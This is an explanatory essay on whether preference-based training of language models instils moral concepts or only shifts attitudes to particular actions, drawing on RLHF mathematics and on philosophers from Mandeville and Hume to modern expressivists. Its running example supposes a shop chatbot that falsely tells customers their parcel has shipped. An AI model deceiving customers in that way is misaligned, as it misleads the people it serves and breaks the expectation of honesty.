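# Whether preference-based training instils moral concepts or only shifts attitudes to particular actions

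## What does preference-based training do to a language model?

Preference-based training is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves, using judgements about which of its outputs is better. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use these methods to make the models helpful and polite, and to stop them from lying, insulting people or assisting with crimes. The process broadly resembles moral education, in that somebody approves of some conduct and disapproves of other conduct, and the conduct changes. How far the resemblance goes depends on the details of the procedure.

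A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by picking a next word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. A network that has had only this training is called a base model.

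Base models learn a great deal about the world and about how people talk, but they make awkward assistants. A University of New Mexico teaching page compares how a base model and a version with further training respond to the same line, in which someone feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model just continues the text, because nothing marks the line as part of a conversation. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* mentions harmful outputs as another drawback. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also point out that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. They describe the remaining task as selecting the desired behaviour from the model's much wider knowledge and abilities.

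### Raters, scores and a penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers fine-tuned language models using the choices of people who picked the best of four continuations of a text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 with the version of this method that became standard for chatbots. Practitioners call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

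OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, raters (the people who compare or score a model's outputs) ranked four to nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

From these comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward r. The fitting rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

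P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula predicts that raters will split evenly between two replies with equal scores, and that they will choose reply A about 88% of the time if it leads by 2 points. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every reply to a given prompt would not change the predictions. Any two raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so a score summarises the preferences of people who often disagree.

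In the last step the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself this process would go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for text that resembles the text it was fitted on. A language model that strays too far may find replies that score well and that no rater would like, or it may collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and the quantity that training tries to maximise becomes

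average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the weight given to this distance. Ouyang and colleagues' starting model was GPT-3 after imitation training, so it was no longer strictly a base model. The 2019 experiments measured the distance from the original language model.

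### The reweighting formula

This maximisation has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive and which was known before them. For any prompt, the best possible model gives each reply a probability that satisfies

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We multiply each reply's starting probability by its factor, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

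Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether a parcel has left the warehouse, and the chatbot has no access to the shipping records. For simplicity, suppose it has only two possible replies. It can admit that it cannot see the records, which the starting model does with probability 0.2, or it can falsely assure the customer that the parcel is on its way, with probability 0.8. The reward model scores the honest reply 2 points higher, and β is 1. The honest reply then has a weight of 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and the false one keeps its weight of 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives a probability of 0.65 for the honest reply and 0.35 for the false one. Training has made the honest reply more likely than the false one, but the model still gives the false one about a third of the time.

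A gap of 2 points is plausible. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a publicly available reward model whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, and estimated that harmless text earned 2.09 points more than harmful text with other features held constant. Setting β = 1, however, only makes the arithmetic easy, and the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 and 0.0325. With β at 0.05, the same 2 points would multiply the odds of the honest reply by e^40 and almost eliminate the lie. This comparison is rough, because reward models differ widely in the scale of their scores and a real training run only approaches the optimum.

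The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on prompts about parcels may change what it writes about refunds. The formula multiplies probabilities that the starting model already assigns, and it does not settle whether this reweighting can create anything new.

### Other sources of preference, and current practice

Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a reward model. The reweighting formula also works backwards, so any shift in a language model's probabilities implies a difference in reward. In the parcel example, the honest reply's probability was multiplied by 3.24 and the false reply's by 0.44. The ratio of these factors is 7.39, and its natural logarithm is 2, which is exactly the gap in reward. Direct preference optimisation puts this implied difference into the Bradley–Terry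 formula and adjusts the language model itself until the formula makes the raters' choices probable. The objective is the same as in training with reinforcement learning, though this method uses none, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the same optimum.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with those of a model working from a short list of principles in plain English. Their method begins with prompts that try to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model answers, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. This newly trained model produces two replies to each prompt, and a judge, also a language model, picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers fit a reward model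 to these choices and to human comparisons for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. Anthropic has used a closely related method to shape its models' character. According to an interview in RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*, the model writes queries relevant to a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait.

None of this changes the mathematics, but it does presuppose a judge that can already apply a word like "harmful". Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, relied on a similar ability when they asked models to avoid bias without defining the term, and found that large models mostly could. Those models had already been through RLHF, so the result alone doesn't show at which stage of training they acquired the concept.

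Developers now combine preference comparisons with other training methods. OpenAI publishes a rule-book of about 28,000 words, the Model Spec. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), raters follow it when they produce preference data, and OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models to consult it while reasoning, before they answer, a technique called deliberative alignment. Anthropic has moved further from the 2022 method. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that when it trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training (training for good conduct rather than skill) was ordinary RLHF on chat conversations. The company has since added documents about the values it wants its models to have, stories about AI systems that behave well, example answers to hard ethical questions, and a wider range of settings for reinforcement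 learning. In a longer account on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic explains that the added documents resemble ordinary pretraining text, so the model learns from them by prediction.

Anthropic sets out the values in a long document it calls a constitution. In the post announcing the current version, Anthropic reports that Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of training material, including rankings of possible responses. People still make some of the comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model includes preference data from reinforcement learning in the training corpus.

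### What the signal leaves out

A rater's preference shows which reply she ranked higher, but not why. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and possible harm, and to put helpfulness first when ranking replies for training. The raters also ticked boxes to record details such as whether a reply gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement, but the reward model was fitted only to the rankings. If a rater prefers the honest answer about the parcel, the ranking is the same whether she objected to the lie, found the honest answer better written, or thought that a false promise would bring in complaints. Reward models do learn such mixtures. The one that Revel and colleagues studied rewarded eloquence and a positive tone as well as harmlessness, and it scored the rejected reply above the chosen one in 26% of pairs.

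Even Constitutional AI, which states its reasons in words, leaves most of them out of the training text. The model's criticism of its first answer explains what was wrong with it, but the training text consists only of the original prompt and the final revision. Leaving out reasons seems to make training less effective. Anthropic trained a model on examples in which it had declined to do something harmful, in scenarios closely matching those of a later test, and the rate of bad behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the company rewrote the same kind of examples to include deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. This was training by imitation, on the company's own test, so it is only indirect evidence about what preference comparisons can do.

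In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, the model replies to a prompt, a reward model scores the reply with a single number, and an algorithm uses that number to alter the model's weights. The model is never told in words that, for example, its reply was a lie and it should not have told it. A scolded child hears the words, sees who is angry and can ask why, whereas this training only changes how likely the model is to give particular replies. Constitutions and rule-books do reach a model as text, reasons included, but separately from the comparisons. When a model is trained on both, it is harder to tell which part of the training is responsible for what the finished model does.

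Suppose the shop's developers train the chatbot until it hardly ever invents a shipment, and also train it against false claims about stock and refunds. The result could mean that the chatbot has learned from its raters that lying to customers is wrong, or only that it has stopped telling the particular lies they marked down. Training can make certain replies rarer without giving the model a general notion of wrongness that it might apply to a forged reference or a broken promise. The model may equally have had that notion before its raters were involved. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because so much of its training consists of human text.

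## What is the difference between having a moral concept and having attitudes to actions?

Here, an attitude to an action is a learned tendency to approve, avoid or refuse a particular kind of action. For example, a shop's chatbot has acquired some of these attitudes if it has stopped inventing shipments and now also avoids false claims about stock and refunds. In people such tendencies usually come with feelings, but the term does not imply that a language model has any. A moral concept is a more general notion, such as *wrong*, that its possessor can apply to new cases, reason with, and use to question earlier judgments.

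A learner can easily have an attitude to an action without having the moral concept. An owner can train a dog to reliably avoid touching the food on the table, but nobody supposes that the dog thinks of taking the food as theft, or that it would think a burglary was wrong.

### What having a concept involves

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but they tend to look for the same abilities in somebody who has one. A person with the concept *lie* can recognise lies, including kinds she has never met, and draw the right inferences from them. If Tom lied to his landlord, she can infer that Tom said something he believed to be false and that the landlord now has less reason to trust him. On one theory, a concept gets its meaning from its place in a web of such inferences. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill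 that language models can learn these inferential roles from text alone, since people leave evidence of them whenever they write. "Justice", for example, has no obvious object to point at, and on this theory its meaning comes from related ideas. Millière and Buckner add that it is unclear whether a model that learns by predicting words acquires the inferences or only simulates them.

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a further condition on how concepts combine, called the generality constraint. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example that someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, someone who can think that lying is wrong and that lending books is generous should be able to consider the thought that lending books is wrong, even if she finds it absurd. The dog's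 aversion to taking food has no separate part meaning "wrong" that could attach to something else.

Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can recombine ideas freely. They test this with artificial datasets in which, for instance, a word appears only as the subject of a sentence during training and then as the object in the test. According to Millière and Buckner, standard language-model architectures are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but at first they failed almost completely on structures absent from their training data, such as deeper nesting of phrases. Researchers later traced some of that failure to quirks of the test data, and removing those quirks improved performance a good deal. These are tests of grammar, so the results weaken a general objection to the idea that neural networks can have concepts, but they don't show that any network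 has the concept *wrong*.

*Wrong* is also an unusual concept because it contains so little description of the action. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) sets out the usual distinction between thin concepts, such as *right* and *wrong*, and thick ones, such as *kind* and *cruel*, which combine evaluation with substantial description. The standards that raters work from, such as harmlessness and truthfulness, are among the more descriptive concepts. A model might learn to recognise harmful replies from the descriptive part alone. To grasp *wrong*, it would have to group together cruelty, a broken promise and a forged reference, which have little in common besides being wrong.

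It is unclear whether thin concepts such as *wrong* depend on thick ones such as *cruel* and *selfish*, or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* considers a comparison with colour. Perhaps nobody can grasp *coloured* without grasping some particular colours, and perhaps *wrong* depends on *cruel* and *selfish* in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because an action can be both selfish and brutal, but nothing can be both red and yellow all over. If it holds even roughly, training a model on harm and dishonesty could lead it to the general notion of wrongness. If thin concepts come first, the model would need that general notion before it could fully understand what it was being trained on.

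Semler suggests that having moral concepts requires at least the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones. The psychologist Elliot Turiel studied this distinction by asking children whether an action would still be wrong if nobody had made a rule against it. Children typically say that if the teacher allowed it, talking without raising a hand would be fine but hitting another child would still be wrong. Suppose the shop's raters mark the chatbot down for using customers' first names, for mentioning a competitor, and for lying, so that each appears in training as a lower score. A chatbot with a moral concept should treat the first two as breaking rules that management could drop, but lying as wrong even if management allowed it.

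### The lying example under test

We might first test the chatbot with a new kind of lie, by having a customer ask for help writing a reference from an employer who does not exist. A refusal would be some evidence that the chatbot has the moral concept, but a broad aversion to false statements would produce the same refusal.

A false sentence that is not a lie is a better way to distinguish the two. Suppose the customer is writing a novel and asks for a scene in which a shopkeeper tells a widow that her parcel is on its way, when he has sold the contents. The scene includes the same sentence that the raters marked down. A chatbot with only an aversion to such sentences may refuse to write it, while one with the concept can write the scene and also explain that the shopkeeper did something wrong and the novelist did not.

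Inference is harder to reproduce with an aversion alone. Consider the sentence "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." Somebody can accept this before deciding whether lying is wrong, so accepting it cannot consist in disapproving of lying. Once she decides that lying is wrong, the conditional commits her to the conclusion that getting her little brother to lie is wrong too. Suppose the shop's manager asks the chatbot to write a script for the courier, who will give customers the false assurance by telephone. Although no rater ever marked down a script, a chatbot that can combine a similar conditional with "lying is wrong" has grounds for objecting.

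The last test is whether the chatbot can apply the concept to its own training. Suppose the raters favoured replies that falsely claimed a discount ends tonight, when it will run all month, because those replies were lively and well written. If "wrong" meant only "marked down by raters" to the chatbot, it would have to say that these replies were not wrong, since the raters had marked them up. A person with the concept can conclude that her teachers praised something they should have condemned. The chatbot need not reach that conclusion, but it should be able to treat whether the replies were wrong as an open question and say what bears on it.

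None of these tests is decisive when the answers come as text. Millière and Buckner stress that performance on a task is at best defeasible evidence of competence, because a model may have been trained on the test items or may rely on superficial cues. Philosophers have discussed the sentence about the little brother for decades, so a large model's training text very probably includes it. Failure can also be misleading, because a model that has the ability may fail for an unrelated reason.

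Researchers can also look inside the network. Millière and Buckner say that an internal state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature and the model uses that information. Researchers usually check the first condition with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In Millière and Buckner's grammar example, a probe might detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. When researchers erased this information from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which showed that it used the information. To test for a moral concept, researchers would likewise check whether the activations distinguish wrong actions from others and whether the model's verdicts and conduct depend on the difference. Millière and Buckner also require that a representation can be mistaken, which a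 mere correlation cannot be. The state must therefore have the function of tracking the feature, which they think a history of training might give it.

### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

An experienced swindler could pass all of these tests. He can recognise a new kind of lie, follow the argument about the little brother, and explain precisely why it is wrong to cheat widows, and still cheat them. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, meaning someone who makes moral judgements as competently as anyone but is not moved by them at all.

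Philosophers disagree about whether a swindler could sincerely judge swindling wrong and yet have no desire to avoid it. Externalists about moral motivation think he could, and that he would mean what everyone means by "wrong". Internalists hold that sincerely judging an action wrong involves at least some motivation to avoid it. On their account, the swindler uses the word only to report what other people call wrong, much as a historian of duelling can say which insults called for a challenge without feeling any urge to issue one.

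Real psychopaths do not settle the matter. Semler mentions two readings of them. On the first, they understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but lack the motivation to act on them. This fits externalism. On the second, wider failures of rational self-control impair their response to reasons. They are then poor examples of amoralists, because lack of concern is not their only problem.

The dispute matters for language models because a base model is a little like the swindler. It may continue one text with careful moral reasoning and another with a fluent fraud, depending on which continuation is more likely. An externalist can say that such a model may already have the concept *wrong*, and that preference-based training adds something that functions like caring. An internalist may reply that the base model has only the inverted-commas version, and that tying the model's conduct to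 it is part of what makes it a moral concept. *Moral competence* can also be defined in different ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack it if the term requires motivation and concern for others. Tests of models usually use a less demanding sense, in which a model must produce morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations.

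It seems best to distinguish understanding a moral concept from caring about it. Experimenters can then measure the model's judgements and its behaviour independently, and internalists, who hold that moral judgement necessarily involves some motivation, can still redescribe the results in their own terms.

### Whether moral concepts require consciousness

Semler argues that moral concepts do not require consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. This matters for the question about training because there is no accepted evidence that language models feel anything, so if moral concepts required feelings, the question might already be settled. In Semler's argument, having a concept is, roughly, being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Some concepts, such as *subtraction* and *atom*, clearly require no particular experience,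 and neither do some that matter to morality, such as *equality*. Other concepts are linked to an experience, but a person can have the concept without having had the experience. For example, someone who has never touched sandpaper can know what it is and that it is rough.

*Pain* is a harder case. Semler grants that someone who has never felt pain lacks part of the concept, but points out that we also think about pain from the outside whenever someone else feels it. A being without feelings could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to work out one's obligations.

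The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp *morally wrong* without mastering moral emotions. He compares a blind person who uses a device to identify the colours of things by the frequency of their light. She can make most of the inferences that sighted people make, but she misses the links between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. Semler replies that this standard is too strict, because it would be odd to say that the blind person has no concept of red. She can also learn that blue calms people, and might work out that red suggests anger because it suggests fire and blood. Semler then appeals to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences, and so would use "wrong" just as we do. This last argument is less persuasive than the others, because anyone who thinks that feeling is part of the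 concept will deny that the zombie has the concept.

Semler's paper responds to the most forceful case on the other side, *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), which argues that to understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has no idea what hurting is. On Véliz's account, values would be items on a list for a machine that feels nothing, perhaps with numerical weights. Véliz requires only some sense of what pain and pleasure are like, so someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

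Semler answers that moral understanding depends less on even this small amount of experience than it seems to. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like, and occasional sadness does not teach anyone what depression is. Véliz could fairly reply that everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler also concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that this is possible is partly speculative.

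Véliz and Semler are also arguing about slightly different things. Véliz's main conclusion is that machines cannot value anything or act for moral reasons, but a machine that can do neither could still sort actions and draw inferences correctly. Some of the argument also treats algorithms as sets of instructions that no one could persuade with reasons, which describes a hand-written program better than a model trained partly on written reasons. Semler's argument leaves open the possibility that existing AI systems have moral concepts but does not claim that any do, so the answer has to come from what models can do.

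### If moral judgements are attitudes

Some moral philosophers reject the contrast we have drawn so far between judging that lying is wrong and having an attitude to lying. In *Frege–Geach problem*, Schroeder (2012) explains that for the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common". "Stealing money is wrong" then means something like "dammit, stealing money!" Later philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, developed this idea into expressivism, which explains what a sentence means by the state of mind it expresses. For "lying is wrong", that state is some negative attitude to lying, usually called disapproval. Hume's theory that moral ideas come from feelings of approval and disapproval is an ancestor of these views.

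An expressivist holds that judging lying to be wrong is simply having an attitude, so they would find it odd to ask whether training gave the chatbot a moral concept or only attitudes. They can still ask whether those attitudes are structured enough to support the kinds of reasoning in which we use the word "wrong".

That work is considerable, and accounting for it has been the main technical difficulty for expressivism. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, traces the objection to Peter Geach and John Searle, who made it independently in the 1960s. Take the following argument:

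1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid, so "wrong" must mean the same thing in the first two lines. But someone who asserts the second line need not disapprove of lying. If "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, then it seems to mean something different after "if", which would make the argument invalid. Questions and denials raise the same difficulty, since nobody expresses disapproval by asking whether lying is wrong.

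R. M. Hare replied that ordinary words pose a similar puzzle. Someone who says "this is not green" does not call anything green, yet "green" keeps its usual meaning, because "not" changes the meaning of the whole sentence in a regular way. Expressivists need an equally regular account of "not", "if" and every other construction in which moral words appear. Blackburn offered one for "if" in 1984. On his account, the second line expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Anyone who accepts the first two lines but rejects the third therefore disapproves of her own combination of attitudes, and has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility".

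Mark van Roojen found a serious problem with this answer. If we replace the second line with "It is wrong to disapprove of lying and not to disapprove of getting your brother to lie," then on Blackburn's account the new line expresses exactly the same attitude as the conditional, so the new argument should be valid too. But it isn't, because even if having these lopsided attitudes is wrong, it doesn't follow that getting your brother to lie is wrong. Schroeder thinks this objection defeated the whole approach, and says that expressivists have since looked for a stricter kind of clash between attitudes, as strict as the one between believing something and believing its opposite.

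The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* separates three things we might say about a man's view of murder, and the same three apply to a chatbot's view of white lies. The chatbot may have no view that white lies are wrong, it may hold that *not* telling them is wrong, or it may hold that they are not wrong. If we can only talk about what the chatbot disapproves of, we can describe the first case (it does not disapprove of white lies) and the second (it disapproves of not telling them), but not the third. This is also a practical problem, because a chatbot that readily tells white lies may have concluded that they are harmless, or it may have no view of them at all.

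It is also not enough for a word to fit grammatically into longer sentences. James Dreier imagines people who used to shout "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention and who now say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. They could also say "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about", but Dreier doubts that we would know what it meant. A language model can put "wrong" anywhere in a sentence that English grammar allows, but that alone is very little evidence that it has the moral concept.

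Even if Blackburn's answer fails as a theory of logic, it suggests testing whether revising one of a model's attitudes leads it to revise others. If the chatbot has three separate aversions, to false claims about shipments, stock and refunds, it could lose one and keep the other two unchanged. Suppose instead that an argument persuaded it that a certain kind of reassuring falsehood was permissible, and it then also revised its view of asking a courier to say it. Its attitudes would be behaving more like judgements. An expressivist could say that the second kind of model has a moral concept and the first does not. Expressivists can therefore still distinguish moral concepts from mere attitudes, by whether the attitudes are connected by reasoning.

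*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that theories on which moral judgements express emotions or attitudes do not fit an AI's own moral judgements well. This is a strong objection to versions that require felt emotion, but a weaker one if disapproval is defined by how a state guides conduct and reasoning.

### Three hypotheses about what training does

Separating concepts from attitudes gives three main possibilities for what preference-based training does. The names used for them here are not established terms in the literature.

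The **creation hypothesis** is that preference training gives the model a moral concept it lacked. If so, a base model should fail tests like those above, even when the prompt makes a moral judgement the natural continuation, and the same model should pass them after training on raters' preferences.

According to the **connection hypothesis**, the model learns the concept from text, and preference training connects that concept to its behavior. The base model should already be able to distinguish wrong actions from others and reason about them. Preference training should change what the model does but leave those abilities largely unchanged. The change in behavior should also extend to wrongs that look nothing like the training examples. For example, a chatbot trained only against lying should become less willing to help with a cruel prank. If researchers disable the internal state that carries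 information about wrongness, the trained refusals should weaken.

According to the **case-by-case hypothesis**, training changes responses to particular kinds of action and involves no moral concept. If so, its effects should fade as new cases become less similar to the old ones in wording or subject, and the model should still refuse when researchers disable any internal state that tracks wrongness. The model could still have learned the concept from text. The chatbot might write a good essay on the ethics of deception, yet not use any of that knowledge when it refuses to invent shipments.

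Carry-over to new cases helps to decide between the connection and case-by-case hypotheses, but it cannot distinguish connection from creation, since both predict it. To distinguish those two, researchers have to examine the model before any preference training. The answer may also differ between kinds of conduct. A model might refuse to explain how to make poisons because of a narrow habit, but avoid deceiving people because of something more general. Carry-over can also be partial. If training on shipments makes the chatbot refuse to forge references but has no effect on its willingness to be cruel, the training has at most engaged a thick concept like *dishonest*, and need not have involved the concept *wrong*.

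## Why did moral sense theorists hold that praise and blame cannot create moral ideas?

In the eighteenth century, Bernard Mandeville argued that people get their ideas of right and wrong from other people's praise and blame. Francis Hutcheson and David Hume replied that praise and blame can change which actions a person approves of, but cannot give her the idea of virtue. Historians call Hutcheson and Hume moral sense theorists because they traced moral ideas to a capacity to feel approval or disapproval when we consider a character or an action.

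### Mandeville's politicians

Mandeville gave his account in an essay on the origin of moral virtue, published in 1714 in *The Fable of the Bees*. He starts by claiming that untaught animals, including humans, care only about pleasing themselves. Anyone who wants to govern people must persuade them to give up things they want for the sake of others, and no ruler could afford to pay them all to do so. But praise costs nothing, and people are proud enough to work for it. In Mandeville's account, as Lander University's teaching notes describe it, clever politicians invented honour and shame, presenting honour as the highest good people could seek and shame as the mark of low animals. They then defined "vice" as gratifying one's appetites and "virtue" as acting against one's impulses. Mandeville summed this up by calling the moral virtues "the political offspring which flattery begot upon pride",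 as quoted in The Grub Street Project's *Bernard Mandeville*.

Mandeville thought parents used the same method on their children. A mother who wants her small son to take off his hat tells him that he is a man, and when he does it again, she calls him a captain, lord mayor or king. The boy then tries hard to become what he imagines people think he is. In Mandeville's view, the desire for praise drove great men too. Alexander the Great, while struggling across a river on campaign, is supposed to have cried out that the Athenians would never believe what dangers he faced to win their praise.

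Mandeville answers the objection that some people do good in secret by arguing that they still enjoy contemplating their own worth. He takes this enjoyment as a sign of pride, as trembling is a sign of fear. He also denies that pity is a virtue, arguing that someone who catches a baby about to fall into a fire has only spared himself the pain of watching it fall. Luban (2015), in *Bernard Mandeville as moralist and materialist*, connects this suspicion of people's motives with a French Augustinian tradition that treated sociability as a mask for vanity and pride.

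The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* points out that Mandeville was explaining where our ideas of virtue come from, as well as our motives. His account of motives is hard to refute, because he can redescribe almost any good deed as pride or pity, but his account of where the ideas come from is more open to objection. He defines shame as a sorrowful reflection on our own unworthiness, which comes from fearing that others do, or might, "deservedly despise us". Somebody who fears deserved contempt already has some notion of deserving it. So if politicians used shame to teach people the difference between virtue and vice, those people apparently already understood part of it.

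### Hutcheson on custom and education

Hutcheson published *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* in 1725, partly as a reaction to Mandeville, according to Online Library of Liberty's *Hutcheson's Moral Philosophy*. His reply depends on what he means by a sense, which he defines as a "Determination of our minds to receive Ideas, independently on our Will" (quoted in Mattey, *Notes on Hume's Treatise*). We cannot choose whether sugar tastes sweet, and Hutcheson thought that we similarly cannot choose whether a generous action pleases us when we consider it. He called the power to receive this kind of pleasure the moral sense.

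The first half of Hutcheson's *Inquiry*, on beauty, includes a section on how far custom, education and example affect our internal senses. Hutcheson grants that they affect them a great deal, but in the words of *Francis Hutcheson's Aesthetics and his Critics in Ireland*, education "only supervenes on our untutored reactions". A Goth may grow up believing that his own people build better than anyone, and his hatred of the Romans may make him dislike their buildings enough to pull them down. But he could not have formed either prejudice without a sense of beauty. Similarly, people blind from birth do not argue over whether purple is finer than scarlet, and no schooling could make them prefer either as a colour.

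In the second half, Hutcheson applies this to virtue, arguing that custom and education give us no new ideas. They can convince us that an action is more useful or more dangerous to us than it looked, and we may come to want or fear it as a result. But they could never have made us find an action admirable or hateful apart from our own advantage if we had no prior capacity to do so.

Hutcheson supports this by comparing approval with self-interest. A greedy man will happily take up a trade he used to despise if he is offered enough money. A reward might also persuade us to follow someone's advice to cheat an orphan, but it would not make us approve of doing it, just as a doctor's advice can persuade us to swallow a medicine without making it taste pleasant. Hutcheson concludes that approval is not a disguised form of self-interest. The example supports that conclusion fairly well, but it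 is weaker evidence about education, because the person who refuses to approve of cheating the orphan is an adult who has heard cheats condemned all her life.

### Hume on the words of praise

Hume agreed with much of what Mandeville said. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that justice is a human invention. People are selfish, generous mainly to their family and friends, and short of goods that others can easily take from them. They learn from experience that everyone does better when they leave one another's possessions alone, so they come to do so without any promise, much as two people rowing a boat pull their oars together. Before they had this convention, they had no property and therefore no idea of justice. Left to themselves, people would even blame a man for putting a stranger's interests before his family's.

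Hume then asks why we regard justice as a virtue as well as a useful arrangement. In a large society, people often overlook their own interest in keeping the rules. Yet they still dislike an injustice that does not affect them, because they share the victim's uneasiness through sympathy, Hume's name for the way feelings pass from one person to another. Politicians encourage this dislike because it makes people easier to govern, and parents teach it to their children from infancy. Hume thinks these lessons can make the sentiments almost as firm as the ones we are born with.

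Hume says that politicians can extend our natural sentiments to new objects, but "nature must furnish the materials". If nobody had ever felt moral approval or disapproval, words such as "honourable" and "blameable" would have meant no more to people than words in an unknown language. He repeats the argument later in the *Treatise* and in *Why Utility pleases*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751).

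We can imagine people who feel hunger, fear and pride, but who never approve or disapprove of anyone's character. Their ruler announces that it is honourable to return a lost purse, and gives a medal to everyone who returns one. His subjects could learn to return purses, to predict which actions will earn medals, and even to use the word "honourable" correctly in most conversations. But it seems they could only mean "the kind of thing the ruler gives medals for", which is not what we mean by the word.

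Mandeville can reasonably answer that "honourable" may have started out meaning something like "high-ranking", which any proud creature can understand. He says that honour, properly speaking, is nothing but the good opinion of others, and he compares a king who hands out titles to one who stamps coins. On this view, the ruler's subjects would understand him to mean that people who return purses are superior to people who keep them.

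Hume's evidence against this is that we approve of people even when our own standing is not involved. In one of his examples, an Athenian statesman got a rival banished, then secretly followed him to offer money and comfort. The exile admired the man who had ruined him, and lamented having to leave a city where even his enemies were so generous. Readers still admire the statesman two thousand years later, although they gain nothing by it. Hume adds in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that we praise some qualities that do little for the public, which is hard to explain if politicians invented praise to serve the public. These examples show that our present idea of virtue is not just an idea of rank or usefulness, though they do not rule out that it developed from one.

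Hume also concedes in *Why Utility pleases* that precept and education can sometimes create a new sentiment of approval or dislike "without any natural principle", and gives superstitious observances as his example. People can learn to feel real disgust at someone who eats the wrong food on the wrong day. Hume's wording suggests why it doesn't follow that teaching could create every moral feeling from nothing. He calls the result a new sentiment *of this kind*, and the believer was already able to disapprove of things before she learned to disapprove of something that nobody naturally disapproves of.

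### The copy principle and the full argument

Hume's claim about unintelligible words depends on his general theory of where ideas come from. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, which opens the *Treatise*, he divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as we feel them, and ideas are the fainter versions we use in thinking. Some ideas are complex, and we can build them ourselves. Hume could imagine a city with golden streets and ruby walls without having seen one, because he had seen gold, rubies and cities. A simple idea, such as red, has no parts to build it from. Hume claims that every simple idea comes from a simple impression that resembles it, a claim philosophers now call the copy principle.

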